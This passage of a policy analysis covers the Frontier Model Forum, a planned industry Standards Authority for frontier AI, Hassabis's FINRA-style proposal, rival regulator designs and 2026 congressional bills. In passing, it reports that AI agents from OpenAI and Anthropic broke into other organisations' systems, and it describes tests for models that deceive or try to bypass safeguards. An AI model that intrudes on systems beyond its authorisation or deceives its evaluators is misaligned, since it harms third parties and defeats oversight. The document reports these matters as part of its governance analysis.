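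### Paying for the Forum and accepting limits

The Forum's activity in 2025 is weak evidence of whether it restrained its members. On 15 April OpenAI revised its own framework and said it might relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection. Its conditions included announcing the change and first checking that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. A week later the Forum began a series of reports, partly funded by OpenAI, on how to put such frameworks into practice.

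Some developers did accept burdensome limits in 2025. In May the Frontier Model Forum published a brief on the level of biological ability at which a model may need further tests or stronger safeguards, and described an emerging industry consensus. Ten days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached its own threshold for dangerous weapons knowledge. In August OpenAI put the reasoning version of GPT-5 in its "High" category for biological risk, which under its own framework requires additional safeguards before release.

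These decisions are some evidence that the companies would restrain themselves without a federal threat. The Forum may have contributed, since its members had been discussing biological thresholds together for months. But both companies had written their own frameworks before the Forum published its guidance, and GPT-5 appeared five days after the European duties began. No member is publicly known to have delayed a release because of a shared standard that no law required, which would be a clearer sign of the Forum's influence.

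## Why do three of its founders plan a second body?

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI want common rules for testing AI models before release, but the Frontier Model Forum doesn't make rules. In the summer of 2026 they hoped the US government would supervise a new body that would make them. When that plan stalled, they went ahead without the government. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had not announced a launch by early December.

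### From an essay to a working group

By July 2026 the leading developers already faced a kind of regulation. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model before release at the government's request. Both companies called these moves excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In August, ARI (2026), a Washington group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A company in that position may want a regulator because published rules are easier to plan around than case-by-case decisions.

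Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the government should regulate the most advanced models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that all three had published detailed views within five weeks. But they wanted different regulators. OpenAI wanted to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing office, and to have federal law override state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out the override far more fully than the measurement methods its plan depended on. Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

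Hassabis published his proposal on 14 July. His model was FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. As Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described it, the new body would work like this:

1. It would choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier, whatever country it came from and whether or not anyone could download it. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.
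2. Developers would voluntarily share each frontier model with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body would test the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests that concerned national security.
4. Once the tests had proved effective, they would become compulsory, and a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

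Industry would provide most of the body's money. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first the body would design its tests with the companies, but later it would write secret tests so that developers couldn't train a model to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

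The idea was popular at first. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI*, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed it and that Altman and Elon Musk had praised it. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. The White House chief of staff was reviewing that plan. The SEC was a natural choice because, according to Kahn, no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation. The comparison with FINRA was loose, however. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* pointed out that FINRA has little to do with approving new investment products, whereas the AI body's main job would be to examine new models.

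Opposition grew in August. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that delaying a release by even a month would significantly risk America's lead over China. He also discussed the plan with President Trump by phone. A White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg had opposed the plan, while another person said he had only asked for appointees who shared Trump's light-touch approach. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had seen merit in Hassabis's idea in July. He now called the planned regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for licences, and proposed a voluntary scheme like the film industry's age ratings.

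The Chinese news service 财联社 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026) that by the end of the summer the White House had in effect shelved a draft executive order that would have created the body. Reports differ on why. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the fullest account of The Information's reporting outside its paywall, 李 blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and from Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan writes that the order lacked support inside the administration, and 财联社 adds that the AI companies disagreed among themselves. All three explanations could be true, since officials had little reason to fight for a plan that divided the industry.

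According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more. Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026) reports that representatives of the three had been meeting regularly since July, prompted by Hassabis's essay. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The Information published the body's proposed name and timetable nine days later.

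By then the working group was discussing who might lead the new body. Candidates included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the White House on AI until June. For scientific adviser, the group considered Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the federal testing office. The group had not approached everyone on the list, so the list is better evidence of the companies' ambitions than of who will take the jobs.

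### What the new body would add

The Standards Authority's reported functions overlap with the Forum's subjects, but the Forum mostly gives advice where the new body would set requirements.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Publishes guidance on how to test | Would set standards and support outside testers; might run tests itself |
| Incidents | Runs a voluntary, confidential channel for warnings | Would write rules on what developers must report |
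| Auditors | Publishes guidance on using outside assessors | Would decide which auditors are qualified |
| Companies' earlier promises | Describes common practice | Would spell out how to carry them out |
| Penalties | None published | Not yet known |
| Members | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Undecided |
| Government supervision | None | None planned at launch |

The incident rules would fill the clearest gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no common disclosure standard when their agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

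Spelling out what earlier promises require could matter just as much. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, nobody had the job of deciding whether it had broken its Seoul promise. The Standards Authority could decide such questions, at least for companies that accepted its judgement.

Enforcement is the largest gap in the plan. Qualifying auditors would give the new body power over them, but not over developers. If a company skipped half of its tests for biological danger, the Standards Authority could strike off an auditor who ignored this, but the company could still release the model unless a customer, an insurer or a government insisted on a clean audit. Brokers obey FINRA because they can't trade without it, but the three companies have not said what a developer would lose by defying their new body.

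The working group has also not decided whether the body should test models itself. Some of its members think the federal testing office has too few resources. The office's director, Chris Fall, also resigned in July after about three months, and Kahn reports that the administration had replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. But duplicating the office's tests would waste scarce experts' time, and large tests would cost far more than the $3 million a year that the Forum's members pay. The companies have not announced a budget for the body.

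Membership is just as unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably be outside the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. It isn't clear how a voluntary body would make them comply.

### Why the founders did not use the Forum

The simplest explanation is that the Forum's members disagree too much. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI supported a federal plan for voluntary vetting of models, while Meta's Zuckerberg joined a last-minute effort to stop the order that would have created it, according to Fortune (2026). Meta was also the only member to refuse the European code of practice. The three companies behind the new body couldn't outvote the rest, because they appoint only half of the Forum's six company directors and each director has one vote. The Forum's policy against lobbying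 was another obstacle, since the first version of the plan depended on persuading the White House, and Hassabis went to Washington to argue for it.

This explanation works for Meta but not for Microsoft, which helped found the Forum. Nadella endorsed Hassabis's proposal within a week, yet none of the reports names Microsoft among the companies planning the new body. Amazon is missing too, and no public quarrel explains its absence. Perhaps the three companies with the most advanced models found it quicker to agree on a text among themselves and invite others later. Nvidia's opposition also can't explain why the three avoided the Forum, because Nvidia isn't a member.

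A less flattering explanation is that companies set up a new body whenever pressure returns. Internet advertisers did this repeatedly after 1998, and their older groups became less active while the new ones received the praise. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Forum made a similar complaint about the Standards Authority, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating another organisation. Sacks was unusually frank when he argued for his ratings scheme, saying that the film industry's standards had prevented more intrusive government action.

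The timing supports this explanation. The government's interventions in June are a more likely cause than the more famous events that became public later. Hassabis published his essay two days before Hugging Face reported the break-in by what turned out to be OpenAI's agents. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies were already talking when Amodei called for coordinated testing and auditing on 12 September. Pressure then kept rising, and in the week of that report 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

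However, the three companies first asked for federal supervision, which the advertisers' groups never wanted, so avoiding supervision was probably not their only motive. They also had an interest in being supervised. By July the alternative was sudden intervention from Washington, and a predictable regulator that they helped to fund and advise would have been better for them as well as for the public.

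Defenders of the Forum can argue that it was a useful first stage. The Forum's *Our purpose*, which dates from its founding, called it "one vehicle" for joint work on safety, so the founders did not expect it to do everything. Its members have since agreed on an outline for safety frameworks and a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. A standards body could build on these, for instance by requiring developers to fix any jailbreak above a certain rating within a week. American electricity companies followed a similar path when Congress made their voluntary reliability standards compulsory.

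There is little evidence that anyone planned the Forum as a first stage. Hassabis's essay doesn't mention it, and the companies have not explained how the two organisations would divide their work. OpenAI also supports another effort, Appia, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Having several standards groups is normal for an industry and need not mean that any of them has failed. But if the Forum was a first stage, the new body should adopt some of its documents, and so far nobody has said that it will.

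The pressure of 2026 best explains the timing, and the members' disagreements are probably part of why the companies decided to start a new body. The companies also wanted a body with more authority than the Forum has, but they could have tried to give the Forum that authority, as Thomas had recommended three months before Hassabis's essay.

### Strengthen the Forum or divide the work

Under Thomas's plan for a supervised Forum with compulsory membership, Meta could vote against a rule but would still have to follow it. The Forum could update tests immediately, subject to the supervising agency's veto, while Congress might take years to amend a law. Safety researchers on loan from the companies would help write the technical rules, because they know how the models work.

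Thomas also thinks the plan is politically realistic. People who want faster innovation dislike having different rules in every state, but can't get Congress to override state laws without support from people worried about safety. Those worried about safety want enforceable rules, but can't pass them if the whole industry objects. A supervised Forum would give each side part of what it wants. But over the summer, just one determined company and one chipmaker helped stall a much weaker measure, which casts some doubt on this view.

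Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 23 July, recommend dividing the work instead. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the federal standards institute. They worry about an arrangement like that of the credit-rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Companies that issued bonds paid the agencies to rate them, so an agency that was too strict could lose customers. To avoid this, they would separate three jobs:

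- **Specifications.** One group would define what counts as "safe" and "tested", without any money from AI companies.
- **Infrastructure.** The companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks.
- **Evaluation.** Public-interest organisations would coordinate the testing. The authors suggest pairing RAND, which has long experience of classified research, with a civil-liberties group such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

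They would also have each developer commit to several years of funding and access together, including access to models it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly shut out evaluators after a bad result. The evaluators would publish general ratings, give detailed findings to the developer in confidence, and send the most dangerous details through classified channels. FINRA has never needed such channels, because its inspections don't produce national security secrets. An organisation that could examine every company's unreleased models would also be an obvious target for spies.

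Nguyen and colleagues sensibly recommend certifying a developer's testing process and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. But Responsible Care's audits of management systems had no discernible effect on emissions, so the monitoring would have to measure what models do, such as how often their safeguards fail.

Thomas's design requires an act of Congress. The design by Nguyen and colleagues requires a large, lasting source of money that doesn't come from AI companies, and they don't name one. The Standards Authority avoids both problems by going without the safeguards in those designs. Its founders would write the rules, qualify the auditors and perhaps test the models, with no agency supervising them and no separation between these jobs.

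Even a law and a supervisor don't guarantee that an industry body will be strict. FINRA can label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting, in an analysis Kahn cites, thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG advises lawyers who sue over securities, so it isn't neutral, but FINRA's former enforcement chief has also complained that its fines are too low to change some large firms' behaviour.

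### Would the leaders write rules against their rivals?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who would write them. Smaller developers had complained in August that the White House was keeping its AI rules private after discussing them with the major companies (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

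Thomas answers that compliance costs hardly matter to companies that already spend billions of dollars on computing power. A hypothetical safety review costing $20 million per model would add 1 percent to the cost of a model that took $2 billion to develop, but 40 percent to the cost of an equally capable model that another company built for $50 million. Waiting 30 days would also hurt a start-up with one product more than a company with several already on sale.

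Thomas's answer is therefore convincing only if frontier models stay expensive. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Claims Journal described as a rival to more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. A regulator could protect small companies by exempting those that spend little, and Thomas's proposed thresholds for computing power, revenue and research spending would do roughly that. But they could also exempt a cheap but dangerous model. Hassabis's benchmarks would cover such a model, though they would also burden small companies. A fee based on revenue would be a reasonable compromise, since FINRA already charges large firms more.

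A rule can also favour the incumbents even if it costs little to follow. Suppose the Standards Authority required developers to withdraw a model within 24 hours if someone found a severe flaw. OpenAI could comply by switching off its own service, but a company that had released an open-weight model could not recall the copies already on other people's computers. There might be a good safety reason for such a rule, so it would be hard to tell whether the people who wrote it were worried about safety or competition.

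Thomas would address this with public comments and a supervising agency that could reject an anticompetitive rule. These protections are useful, but a start-up may not have the lawyers to use them. Nguyen and colleagues would stop the companies from funding the writing of specifications, which addresses the motive more directly. However, they reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and none for smaller developers. The large companies would also still pay for the testing tools, and could influence the results by choosing which dangers were easy to measure.

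The objection is strongest against the Standards Authority as reported. The first assessments would exempt Meta and many open-weight developers, sparing them the cost, but the new body would also set the benchmarks that determine when their exemption ends. Hassabis wanted open-source representatives on the board, but the three companies have not said whether they will include them. Antitrust law offers excluded rivals some protection, especially because Congress has not given this body the permission it gave the stockbrokers' association. But a lawsuit could take years, and a small developer might not survive that long.

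### The accord and the bills in Congress

Five days after The Information's report, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump. The administration, which now calls all AI "super intelligence", named it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

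The accord brought in Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the proposed regulator, so the White House could evidently recruit companies that the three labs could not. The accord also makes the Standards Authority's work more urgent. If the Authority launches in early 2027, the companies will have hired their auditors before it can say which auditors are qualified. It would have to approve auditors its founders had already chosen, or tell the founders to replace them.

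A government backstop is a public authority that can step in when an industry body fails to act. The accord is a poor backstop because a company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no set penalty. The administration has other ways to punish a developer, as Anthropic learned from the export controls in June. But an industry body can't easily warn a member that defiance will bring government action if nobody knows what would prompt it.

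Congress is considering three stronger measures, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Distinctive feature | How it would work beside an industry body |
|---|---|---|
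| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | The industry could write standards, and the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | The regulator would decide, so the industry body would mainly help companies prepare |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could notice failures that a company hid from the industry body |

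Any of the three could be a backstop, because each includes the power to stop a model. At Peach Bottom, INPO needed a regulator that could shut down the plant. The MONITOR Act would be the strictest, since a developer could not release an advanced model until the government approved it. The FRONTIER Act would give the largest role to the Standards Authority, but would work as a backstop only if officials were willing to overrule the Authority.

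The SAFE AI Act comes closest to solving the problem of hidden failures, and it has one Republican backer. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and today's models would be long out of date by then.

None of the bills would by itself turn the Standards Authority into another FINRA, because they would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, while the explicit authority to delegate powers to an industry body belongs to the SEC. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety research organisation, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but told Kahn's readers that it needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. Congress would have to write that roadmap into one of the bills, for instance by telling the Commerce Department to recognise an industry body, approve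 its rules and hear appeals from companies the body punished.

Until Congress acts, state law is the closest American substitute. California can't order a company to obey the Standards Authority, but it could fine a large developer that failed to report a critical incident to the state, even if the industry's own rules didn't require the report.
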